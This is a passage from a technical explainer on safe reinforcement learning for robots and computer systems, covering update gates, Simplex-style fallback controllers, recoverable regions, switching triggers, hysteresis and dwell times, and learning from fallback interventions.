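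Scrivens also calculated $L$ mathematically for controllers of different sizes. With 240 weights, the resulting radius was about 13 times smaller than the sampled one, and with 17,408 weights it was over 700 times smaller. The problem would probably be worse for a walking robot, because a tiny change in a joint angle can determine whether a foot clears a step or catches it. The robot's path may therefore change abruptly, and no useful $L$ may exist.

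Even a correct $L$ protects only the verified scenarios. In an experiment with a language model that used 10 test prompts as the scenarios, all 42 full checks passed. In a separate run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 full checks failed, and the final model did not pass. For a controller, the distance check can reduce the simulations needed between full tests, but it cannot make up for a short list of scenarios.

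### The claim that learned gates must fail

Scrivens further argues that gates based on learned classifiers, which predict from an update's features whether it is safe, cannot work indefinitely. Scrivens requires that, over an endless series of updates, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe update add up to a finite total and the probabilities of accepting a safe one add up to infinity, so that improvement never stops.

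If safe and unsafe updates have overlapping features, then at update $n$

$$\text{share of safe updates accepted} \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1,$$

where $\delta_n$ is the share of unsafe updates accepted, and $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap. Suppose the gate gets stricter so that $\delta_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^p$, with $p$ above 1. Provided the overlap meets a further mathematical condition, both totals are then finite. The cost is already high over a limited run. If safe and unsafe updates differ by one standard deviation and the gate may accept 0.1% of unsafe ones, even the best classifier accepts only about 18 of 1,000 safe updates.

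The companion paper reports that all 18 classifier gates tested on the 240-weight controller failed. Many were poor at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. Over 200 steps, five standard classifiers accepted 21% to 30% of unsafe changes and only 26% to 43% of safe ones. But even an accurate gate fails the first requirement over an endless run if its error rate is constant. In a synthetic test where safe and unsafe changes were easier to tell apart, a classifier that accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones also counted as a failure.

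The classifiers were also tested on a different task from the distance check. They judged random changes about 30 times as large as those in the distance check's successful run. The distance check accepted none of the changes when it was tested on the larger ones.

The theorem depends on how fast the permitted errors shrink. Scrivens acknowledges that both requirements can hold if $\delta_n$ falls more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, although acceptances then grow very slowly. A more practical exception is a gate that uses more evidence as it gets stricter, which reduces the overlap. Two of the three safe-learning gates in the companion paper stopped accepting unsafe changes once they could run full simulations. Ma and Wu's gate also tightens its error limit fast enough to keep the total finite, yet the number of episode pairs it needs to certify an unchanged skill grows only from 117 at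 the first attempt to 386 at the thousandth.

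## Switching to a fallback controller during operation

A policy that has passed every test can still meet a situation the tests didn't cover. If a robot is about to hit something, there is no time to run test episodes or evaluate an older checkpoint, so a second controller has to take over at once. Many systems that do this follow Simplex, a software architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

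### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to upgrade the software of machines that had to keep running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had developed a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

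Critical systems often ran copies of one program on several computers and used the output that most of them agreed on. This protects against a broken computer, but it makes upgrades either useless or dangerous. If a minority of the computers run the new version, the old version always outvotes it. If the majority run it, a bug in it brings down the system.

Simplex uses two different programs instead of copies of the same one. They can give different commands as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which don't work as well as a pressurised cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

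The architecture has three parts:

- The *high-performance controller* does the work most of the time, although nobody has proved it safe. In newer systems it is often a neural network.
- The *fallback controller* performs worse but is simple enough to analyse thoroughly.
- The *monitor* watches the state of the machine and selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

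Switching to a fallback suits a controller that keeps learning, because the safety argument depends only on the fallback and the monitor. The walking robot's policy could change every six minutes without anyone having to verify the fallback again.

### The recoverable region

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of safe states, such as all those in which a car is not touching a wall. The recoverable region is

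$$\mathcal{R} = \{x_0 : \text{if the fallback takes over at } x_0, \text{ then } x(t) \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\},$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ after the switch. The condition must hold under every disturbance that the designers allow for, such as a slope or a gust of wind.

A state can be safe but not recoverable. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². It needs

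$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ m}$$

to stop, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the braking rate. At 2 metres from the wall it has not hit anything yet, but no switch can save it. At 1 m/s, the same position would be perfectly safe because the car could stop within 10 centimetres. The recoverable region therefore has to include speed as well as position.

If the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds, switching at 10 metres is too late. The learned controller keeps control until the next check, and during that time it might accelerate, by at most 2 m/s². The car would then travel

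$$10 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 1.01 \text{ m}$$

and reach 10.2 m/s, at which speed it needs $10.2^2/10 = 10.40$ metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the wall is less than 11.41 metres away.

A monitor that checks only whether the car is in the recoverable region now would make a mistake at 10.3 metres from the wall. The car can still stop, so this monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. If that controller accelerates, the car is 9.29 metres from the wall at the next check and needs 10.40 metres to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 3.3 m/s.

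The calculation assumes the worst command the learned controller could give. If the monitor can read the actual command first, it can often wait longer before switching. A command to hold the speed at 10 m/s is acceptable down to 11.0 metres from the wall, since the car will be 10 metres away at the next check. Increasing the time between checks to half a second raises the worst-case switching distance from 11.4 to 17.4 metres.

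### Estimating the region for a real machine

The recoverable region is harder to write down for most machines than for the car, so engineers estimate it and try to exclude all unrecoverable states from the estimate.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm. A neural network normally keeps the pole upright, and the fallback is a textbook controller whose command is a weighted sum of the errors in two angles and two speeds. The estimated region is an ellipsoid,

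$$x^\top P x < 1,$$

where $x$ lists those four errors and the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region.

An index using only the pole's angle and speed, for example, might be $(\text{angle}/10)^2 + (\text{speed}/50)^2$, in degrees and degrees per second. An angle of 6 and a speed of 30 give 0.72, so the network stays in control. An angle of 8 and a speed of 40 give 1.28, so the fallback takes over. In the experiment shown in detail, a push tipped the pole towards a fall while the neural network was in control. The monitor then switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back to balance.

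Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, as in the car example. To save computing time, their monitor checks only the current state, and they report that this never caused a failure. This is probably because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, so a state just outside it is still recoverable. They simulated the fallback from points on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states.

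An estimate that leaves out many recoverable states is *conservative*. It protects the machine against modelling errors, but it also takes control from the learned policy unnecessarily. Suppose the car's designers allow for a wet road by assuming that the car brakes at only 3 m/s². The monitor then switches at 18.4 metres instead of 11.4. Even on a dry road, the learned controller could never use the seven metres in between at that speed.

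### Several fallback controllers

Having more than one fallback can reduce conservatism, since each may recover from states that the others cannot. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues built such a system in October 2026 for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

Safety filters and blending are two alternatives to switching. A safety filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step and can make the commands jitter near the edge of the safe region. Blending averages the two controllers' commands, which can cancel each other out, as when one controller steers left around a post, the other steers right, and the average steers straight into it.

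Most of the work in Jäger and colleagues' design happens before the robot drives. For each fallback:

1. An algorithm finds a small region around the path in which the fallback provably steers the robot back towards it, however sharply the path bends within the design limits.
2. It divides all combinations of sideways position and heading into cells and, for each narrow range of path curvature, calculates bounds on everywhere the robot could go from each cell.
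3. It certifies a cell if the robot always stays within a metre of the path and enters the small region within 3.5 seconds. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again, up to a limit.

This takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While driving, the monitor estimates the path's curvatures over the next few seconds and accepts only states certified for all of them. A robot on a gentle bend therefore doesn't have to satisfy the limits for a sharp one. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control step.

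The curvature estimate is a source of error. Estimating over a long stretch of path gives a smooth result but can hide a sharp turn, while estimating over a short stretch makes the result sensitive to noise and causes needless switches.

The final design has two fallbacks. The slow one drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the fast one drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The learned controller keeps control while at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, the fallback that most recently met this condition takes over.

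In simulation, Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds and repeated this 1,000 times per setup. The monitor predicted one control step ahead.

| Fallbacks | Average distance from path at switch | Largest distance at switch | Largest distance reached | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.41 m | 0.60 m | 0.98 m | 2.8 s |
| Fast only | 0.39 m | 0.66 m | 0.96 m | 2.3 s |
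| Both | 0.44 m | 0.71 m | 0.97 m | 2.5 s |

The robot always stayed within a metre of the path. Having both fallbacks let the main controller go 3 to 5 centimetres further from the path on average before the switch, which is a modest gain.

These simulations and the certification used the same simplified equations, which leave out wheel slip and motor delays. On the real robot, one-step prediction failed badly. The next table shows the robot's largest distance from the path on three circular tracks, depending on how far ahead the monitor predicted.

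| Prediction | Slow fallback only | Fast fallback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With half a second of prediction, each fallback was safe by itself, but combining them broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues trace these failures to switching to the fast fallback during a recovery, so the extra flexibility that helped in simulation caused failures on hardware.

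Only a prediction of 0.75 seconds kept every setup within the limit. It did so in all 70 interventions, which is good evidence, but the true failure rate could still be around 4%. The longer prediction is a margin chosen by experiment, so the robot's safety no longer follows from the mathematical certificate. It also brings back some conservatism, since the robot never used more than 68 centimetres of the metre it was allowed.

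In the final test, the main controller was a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver. With both fallbacks and a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs of an urban track and stayed within 41 centimetres of the path. The fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The network was not learning during these runs, so they do not show how often a policy that is still exploring would trigger the switch.

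### Triggers that do not need a known region

Predicting whether the machine will leave the recoverable region requires a model of the machine and an analysis of the fallback controller. If either is missing, engineers use other signals.

A learned risk estimate is one option. *Recovery RL* (2021) trains two policies, one for the task and one for avoiding violations such as collisions. According to Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, a *safety critic* first learns from recorded violations and then estimates the discounted probability that the task policy's proposed action will lead to another. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. In symbols, the safety critic estimates

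$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 at the step when a violation happens and 0 otherwise.

The discount factor and the threshold together determine how early the switch happens. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall that is certain to happen in 5 steps has a risk of $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and one that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a risk of 0.12. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over 11 steps before a certain fall, which is about a fifth of a second for the walking robot. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 without changing the threshold would move the switch to 119 steps before the fall and probably cause many more unnecessary switches.

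A learned estimate can cover dangers that are hard to write as equations, such as a cable that snags. But it needs examples of violations, and it may misjudge dangers that those examples do not include. A risk threshold also does not guarantee that the recovery policy can still succeed. SAILR, a related method that Malaniya and colleagues describe, partly addresses this by comparing the proposed action with the backup policy's action. It switches only if the proposed action has a sufficiently higher expected cost.

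Uncertainty is another possible trigger. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) compared three measures of it for a learned controller that chooses the quality of streamed video:

- how unlike the training data the recent network conditions are
- how much several separately trained policies disagree about what to do
- how much several separately trained critics disagree about the reward to come

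When one of these signals is too high, the system switches to a simple rule based on how much video has already been downloaded. The learned controller did better than simple rules under the conditions it was trained for, but worse under others. Switching when uncertainty is high is meant to avoid that worse performance while keeping the learned controller's advantage under its training conditions.

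The three signals can disagree. For example, when a connection is faster than any in the training data, every policy may still pick the highest video quality and every critic may predict a good result. An alarm for unfamiliar conditions would then switch to the fallback unnecessarily. Disagreement between critics is more relevant because it concerns the expected result. But neural networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If that data includes no connections that drop out every ten seconds, the networks may agree on a poor choice.

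When the danger is physical, measuring uncertainty is a weak substitute for checking whether the system is in a recoverable region. A car may be in a familiar situation where all the networks' predictions agree, and still be too close to the wall to stop.

The alarms described earlier, which detect a fall in average reward, respond much too late to prevent physical damage. Even for a sudden 30-point fall, the faster of the two needed about two episodes, or 25 seconds, in which the car would travel 250 metres. The average may not even fall before a crash, because a car that earns reward for speed earns more as it accelerates towards the wall, and its reward drops only when it hits it.

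| Trigger | What it requires | How it can miss a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exit from the recoverable region | A model of the machine and an analysed fallback | The model is wrong |
| Learned risk | Examples of violations | The examples do not cover this danger |
| Uncertainty | A record of the training data, or several trained networks | The situation is familiar, or the networks share a mistake |
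| Falling average reward | Many rewards | The damage happens first |

### Fallbacks in computer systems

Computer systems are often easier to protect than robots because their failures develop more slowly and many are reversible. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) uses these properties in a design called training wheels.

Their example is a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among servers. If a server is slow to answer, the load balancer can send a copy of the request to another one. Copies shorten the wait when the servers are quiet, but they can overwhelm busy ones. Suppose the requests take up 60% of the servers' capacity. Sending every request to two servers raises the load to 120%, so the queues grow without limit.

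The learned policy chooses a server for each request and how long to wait before sending a copy. If any queue reaches 100 requests, the fallback takes over. It sends each new request to the shortest queue, makes no copies, and stays in control until all the queues are empty. The fallback can empty the queues from any starting point as long as the total load is below the servers' capacity.

The learner receives a penalty whenever the fallback is active. Without this penalty, an untrained policy would learn to trigger the fallback quickly, because the fallback collects more reward than the policy's random choices. The next section covers learning from interventions.

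Mao and colleagues tested the design on ten simulated servers of different speeds while the policy kept learning. They changed the mix of requests, then doubled the arrival rate, then shuffled the servers' speeds. After each change, the policy soon let a queue grow past 100, and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300, and response times stayed below the 100-millisecond target, except for a few that seem to have exceeded it early in training. The policy then adapted to the new conditions. On the two workloads reported in detail, it responded 9.8% and 11.5% faster than the best fixed rule.

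Without the fallback, the learner's queues were growing without limit within the first 1% of the experiment, and it could not make up for its earlier mistakes. This is strong evidence that the fallback made online learning possible here, as well as limiting the damage. The fallback also gave the learner better data, because a policy learns very little from a system stuck with an endless backlog.

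The queue rose well beyond the threshold of 100, but this only meant longer waits. Such an overshoot would be unacceptable if the threshold marked the distance to a wall. Mao and colleagues expect the approach to suit systems in which the effects of a bad action fade with time. They contrast these with self-driving cars, which in their view have no fallback that is guaranteed to be safe. For some computer systems, they suggest a trigger based on performance. For example, a video company could run a simple rule on some of its streams at all times and switch to that rule if the learned policy did much worse.

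A full handover is not always necessary. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki search for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several established algorithms. They then compare its choices with those of the best algorithm and turn recurring mistakes into short rules, such as sending less data in a certain kind of situation. The rules override the learned controller only in those situations.

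The search found conditions in which three controllers performed 43% to 64% worse than was achievable, and the rules closed 79% to 85% of that gap. Retraining was less successful. In one scenario, one controller had achieved 94% less throughput than a standard algorithm. Further training on difficult scenarios reduced that gap but made it worse on a test it had previously done well on. The rules avoid this side effect, but they cover only weaknesses similar to those the search found.

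### A fielded example

*Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (Google and DeepMind, August 2018) describes a learned controller with fallback rules that Google has used to cool its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded settings it had low confidence in and picked the most efficient of the rest that satisfied a list of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings again before applying them.

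If the learned system broke a constraint or the operators switched it off, control passed to the ordinary rules that had run the cooling before. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to around 30% as the system gathered data.

Cooling suits a fallback controller because temperatures change slowly. If a bad setting could warm a room by at most 0.2 °C per minute, a monitor that checked every five minutes would need a margin of only 1 °C, plus any warming before the fallback took effect. The old rules had also kept the building cool for years, so the engineers had much better evidence that their fallback worked than most robot builders have.

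A 2022 report from the same programme, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes live experiments that saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two other facilities.

### A wrapper that preserves goal-reaching

A fallback can also guarantee that the system eventually completes its task. CALF-Wrapper, which Malaniya and colleagues published in November 2026, combines a trained policy with a fallback known to reach a goal, such as an upright pendulum, and stay there. At each step, the method uses the trained policy's critic to choose between the two controllers. It does not require a model of the machine.

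The wrapper stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first situation. The learned policy acts if the critic's estimate for the current situation satisfies

$$\hat v(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a small minimum improvement. The new estimate then becomes the reference. If the estimate has not improved enough, the learned policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise the fallback acts. By default, the fallback also acts whenever the system is at the goal.

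If the critic's estimates can never exceed some maximum $\bar v$, the reference can rise at most $(\bar v - v_0^\dagger)/\nu$ times, where $v_0^\dagger$ is its starting value. The probabilities of the random choices have a finite sum, so the random choices also stop eventually. From then on, only the fallback acts. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least $p$ from every possible state, so does the combination.

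Learned critics can produce inflated estimates, as described earlier, but the guarantee requires only that the estimates have an upper bound, not that they be accurate. An engineer can impose this bound by capping the critic's output.

The first theorem guarantees only that the system eventually reaches the goal, which could take much longer than an episode. In the pendulum experiment, the cap was 0 and $\nu$ was 0.0155. If the first estimate were −300, the reference could rise more than 19,000 times before reaching the cap, while an episode lasted only 200 steps. A second theorem limits how long reaching the goal can take, but it requires stronger assumptions, and those limits were not calculated in the experiments.

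The table compares the wrapper, in a cautious setting, with its two components on three simulated tasks. Each entry gives the average return and the share of 100 episodes that ended at the goal.

| Task | Fallback | Learned policy | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −203, 100% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −481, 100% |
| Steering an underwater vehicle | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −498, 100% |

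The wrapper had a higher average return than either controller alone, even though the fallback chose about 84% of the actions. The learned policy seems to have helped most at the start of an episode, when the system was far from the goal.

Less cautious settings can fail within an episode. On a fourth task, in which a robot must collect a treasure before driving to its goal, the robot reached the goal in only 6% of episodes under one such setting, compared with 100% under the fallback. After 1,000 steps, the random rule still selected the learned policy nearly half the time. The guarantee still held, because it does not cover any fixed number of steps.

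The wrapper can also earn a lower return than the fallback alone. With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still reached the goal every time under the cautious setting, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback. An engineer should therefore compare the two on the actual task before using the wrapper.

Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety limits. It also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state, which excludes systems that can be irreversibly damaged. A walking robot meets this assumption only if the fallback can get the robot up after any fall and no fall breaks anything. The wrapper may help ensure that a robot returns to its charging station, but the robot would still need a Simplex-style monitor to keep it from driving down the stairs.

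### Faults shared by the monitor and the controller

A monitor is useful only if it works when the learned controller fails. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens about once every million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous mistakes have a cause that also disables the monitor, accidents happen about once every 91,000 hours. Improving the monitor's accuracy on the other 99% would make little difference.

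Software is one possible shared cause. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network under Linux, and the monitor and fallback under a separate, simpler operating system on the same chip. A small program called a hypervisor kept the two apart, so a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side should not reach the fallback. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's command did not arrive on time, which was a real possibility because the slowest response took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

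Separate software does not protect against a faulty sensor that both controllers depend on. In the pole experiment, the safe side read the angles and sent them to the network. If a sensor had reported that a tilting pole was upright, the network would have responded wrongly and the monitor would not have switched to the fallback. A second sensor of a different type reduces this risk.

A completely separate monitor is more conservative because it cannot use any of the learned system's results. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for self-driving cars. In an earlier design, a simple detector looks for obstacles in laser measurements and brings the car to a full stop if the neural network has missed one. The detector cannot recognise lanes, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. In the new design, the detector can use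 the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles only if the borrowed information is independent of the function that the monitor protects. If the monitor used the output of an earlier processing step that also feeds the network's obstacle detector, one fault in that step could disrupt both the monitor and the detector. If the fault disrupted the monitor half the time, and the missed obstacle then affected the driving half the time, a quarter of the cases that the original monitor would have caught would go undetected.

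Independence is hard to establish in practice. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. In their test system, however, one neural network performs both tasks using the same camera and laser data, so dirt on the camera could degrade both. The analysis assumes that sensors never fail and that the lane estimates are correct.

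Keeping physical damage from affecting both controllers is especially hard because they share motors and joints. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that damage can change how a machine responds to commands, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work.

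## Returning control and learning from interventions

Once a fallback has steadied the robot, a person or program has to decide when to return control to the learned policy. In early Simplex systems, a controller that had given one unrecoverable command stayed off until a person re-enabled it, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That suits an occasional software upgrade, but a learning robot that stumbles several times an hour would run on the fallback most of the time.

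Returning control is a separate decision from taking it. The monitor takes control from the learned policy if waiting any longer could put the robot in a state from which the fallback can't recover it. Before returning control, the monitor has to estimate whether the policy is likely to keep the robot recoverable for a while. A robot that has only just re-entered the recoverable region is safe for the moment, but the same policy may immediately drive it out again.

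### Rapid switching

Suppose the fallback takes over when the walking robot's tilt reaches 15 degrees and returns control to the policy as soon as the tilt drops below 15. On this floor, the policy adds 2 degrees of tilt per control step and the fallback removes 2. The table compares this rule with one that returns control only at 8 degrees or less.

| Step | Tilt, return below 15° | In control | Tilt, return at 8° | In control |
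|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14° | Policy | 14° | Policy |
| 1 | 16° | Fallback | 16° | Fallback |
| 2 | 14° | Policy | 14° | Fallback |
| 3 | 16° | Fallback | 12° | Fallback |
| 4 | 14° | Policy | 10° | Fallback |
| 5 | 16° | Fallback | 8° | Policy |
| 6 | 14° | Policy | 10° | Policy |
| 7 | 16° | Fallback | 12° | Policy |
| 8 | 14° | Policy | 14° | Policy |
| 9 | 16° | Fallback | 16° | Fallback |

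With a single threshold, control switches 50 times a second and the robot stays near the edge. Engineers call this *chattering*. The gap between the two thresholds, known as hysteresis, reduces the number of switches from nine to three. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a gap guarantees a minimum time between switches. Here, the tilt changes by at most 2 degrees per step, so crossing the 7-degree gap takes at least four steps.

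An engineer can also set a minimum time directly, called a *dwell time*. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, explain that switching too often can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose that $t$ steps after either controller takes over, the robot's distance from balance is at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times what it was at the switch. A $\kappa$ above 1 allows for an initial jolt, and a $\rho$ below 1 means that the robot then settles. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$, switching at every step could multiply the distance by up to 2.7 each time. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) therefore requires a dwell time of

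$$\tau > \frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln (1/\rho)},$$

which is 10.4 steps in this case. After 11 steps the factor is 0.94, so the robot ends each period closer to balance than it began.

That rule delays every switch, but a safety monitor must be able to switch to the fallback at any moment. Jäger and colleagues apply the dwell time only to the return. The policy regains control once that time has passed and its next command would keep the robot inside the safe region.

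The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that a short dwell time risks instability and a long one makes the system slow to respond. In the example, a dwell time of four steps would produce the same trace as the 8-degree threshold. But on a slope where the fallback removes only half a degree per step, the tilt would still be 14 degrees after four steps, and the policy would get control back too early. With a threshold, the fallback would keep control until the measured tilt was low enough, though one noisy sensor reading could end it too soon. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) combines a threshold with a dwell time, so control returns only after the risk has stayed acceptable for a set number of seconds.

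None of these rules changes the policy, so in the table the robot tips over again four steps after the policy gets control back.

### Retraining while the fallback drives

Neural Simplex, the 2019 design by Phan and colleagues, retrains the learned controller during each takeover. While the fallback is in control, the neural network runs in shadow mode, meaning it still outputs commands but they don't reach the motors. A simulator predicts the state each command would have led to one step later. The network receives a large penalty if that state is outside the recoverable region and the ordinary task reward otherwise, and it is updated once per step.

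Phan and colleagues describe two conditions for returning control to the network. The system can simulate the network for the next $T$ steps and return control if the network would not trigger another takeover. Or it can wait until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary, which needs less computation but doesn't account for where the network would steer next.

A simulated rover used the distance rule as it drove between 12 obstacles to reach a target. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would leave an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres, and control returns to the learning controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs at least five control steps to cover the 0.4 metres between these two thresholds.

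The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for about 71,000 steps, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a fallback at each stage, using the same 1,000 starting points.

| Updates during takeovers | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | −9,137 |
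| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | −684 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because takeovers happen where the network is weak. But the obstacles never moved, and the simulator used to check the network's proposals was a perfect copy of the rover's world, which a real robot doesn't have.

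The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin to keep a patient's blood sugar between 4 and 11 mmol/L. No command can undo an overdose, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original network gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The average return rose from 824 to 2,402. They report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers that should each have caused at least one.

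### A student and a teacher on a real robot

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) brought this kind of learning to a real four-legged robot in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*. The learned policy is the *student*, and the fallback is the *teacher*, a controller that uses a physical model of the robot and is designed only for safety. A *coordinator* switches between them.

The coordinator computes an index $s^\top P s$ from the robot's state, like the one that Nesti and colleagues used for the balancing pole, and 1 again marks the edge of the safe region. At 0.65 the teacher takes over, and it keeps control for 10 steps. It aims for a point closer to the centre of the region, and the design guarantees that a similar index of the distance to that point shrinks to at most a fraction $\beta$ of its value at each step. To bring this index from $d_0$ down to $\delta$, the teacher needs

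$$\tau \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/d_0)}{\ln \beta}$$

steps. With $\beta = 0.8$, reducing the index from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 11 steps. The dwell time therefore follows from how quickly the teacher can calm the robot, which is a better basis than guesswork. It also gives the student more examples, because the system replaces the student's action with the teacher's in the replay buffer at every step of the takeover.

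The student had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s. The safety limits allowed the robot's height to vary by 12 centimetres and its heading by about 11 degrees. The simulator-trained policy broke these limits on the real robot, and continued learning without a teacher did not make it reliably safe. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits in all five episodes that Cao and colleagues show, including the first. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds, they switched the teacher off and the student walked safely. Five minutes of training is fast, but this is a demonstration on one robot, and they do not report how often it would succeed.

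The follow-up, *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), keeps the student's and the teacher's experience in separate replay buffers. The closer the robot is to its safety limits, the more the student trains on the teacher's examples. In the simplest setting, when the index of this closeness is 0.3, 30 of every 100 training samples come from the teacher, and when it is 1, all of them do. Rescues are rare in a robot's history, so uniform sampling would mostly miss them.

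On the real quadruped, the student again learned to walk safely without the teacher within 20 episodes. The full system also kept the robot safe through kicks, a side push and a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back. In a simulation with uneven ground and unexpected ice, the system reached all four waypoints in 45.3 seconds, while the teacher alone took 55.5 seconds and used 23% more energy. Neural Simplex hit an obstacle after two waypoints. The comparison includes only one run per method, and the safety proof assumes the teacher's model error never exceeds a set limit.

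### Who gets the credit for a rescue?

During a takeover, the fallback controller chooses the robot's actions. A learning algorithm that treats these actions as the policy's own will credit the policy with recoveries that the fallback made.

Suppose the walking robot makes two decisions. It first takes a long stride with probability $p = 0.5$ and otherwise a short one. A short stride earns 1 point and leaves the robot upright, and the robot earns another point at the next step. A long stride earns 2 points but tips the robot. The robot can then step back, which earns 1 point, or push on, which ends in a fall and loses 10 points. The policy would step back with probability $q = 0.1$, but the fallback takes over and always steps back.

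The average return of the robot with its fallback is

$$J = p\,(2+1) + (1-p)(1+1) = 2 + p.$$

Raising $p$ therefore increases the return at a rate of 1. Changing $q$ has no effect, because the fallback makes that decision. An algorithm such as PPO estimates these rates from recorded actions. It multiplies the reward that followed each action by the derivative of the logarithm of the action's probability. If it mistakes the fallback's step back for the policy's choice, its estimate for $q$ is

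$$\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{chance of a long stride}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{0.1}}_{\text{derivative of } \ln q} \times \underbrace{1}_{\text{reward}} = 5,$$

when the correct answer is 0. The false signal is five times as strong as the real one, and because all decisions share the same network weights, it also disturbs how the robot walks when it is upright. In this case it at least points towards a sensible action. If the fallback had stepped back and the robot had fallen anyway, the same error would have taught the policy to push on.

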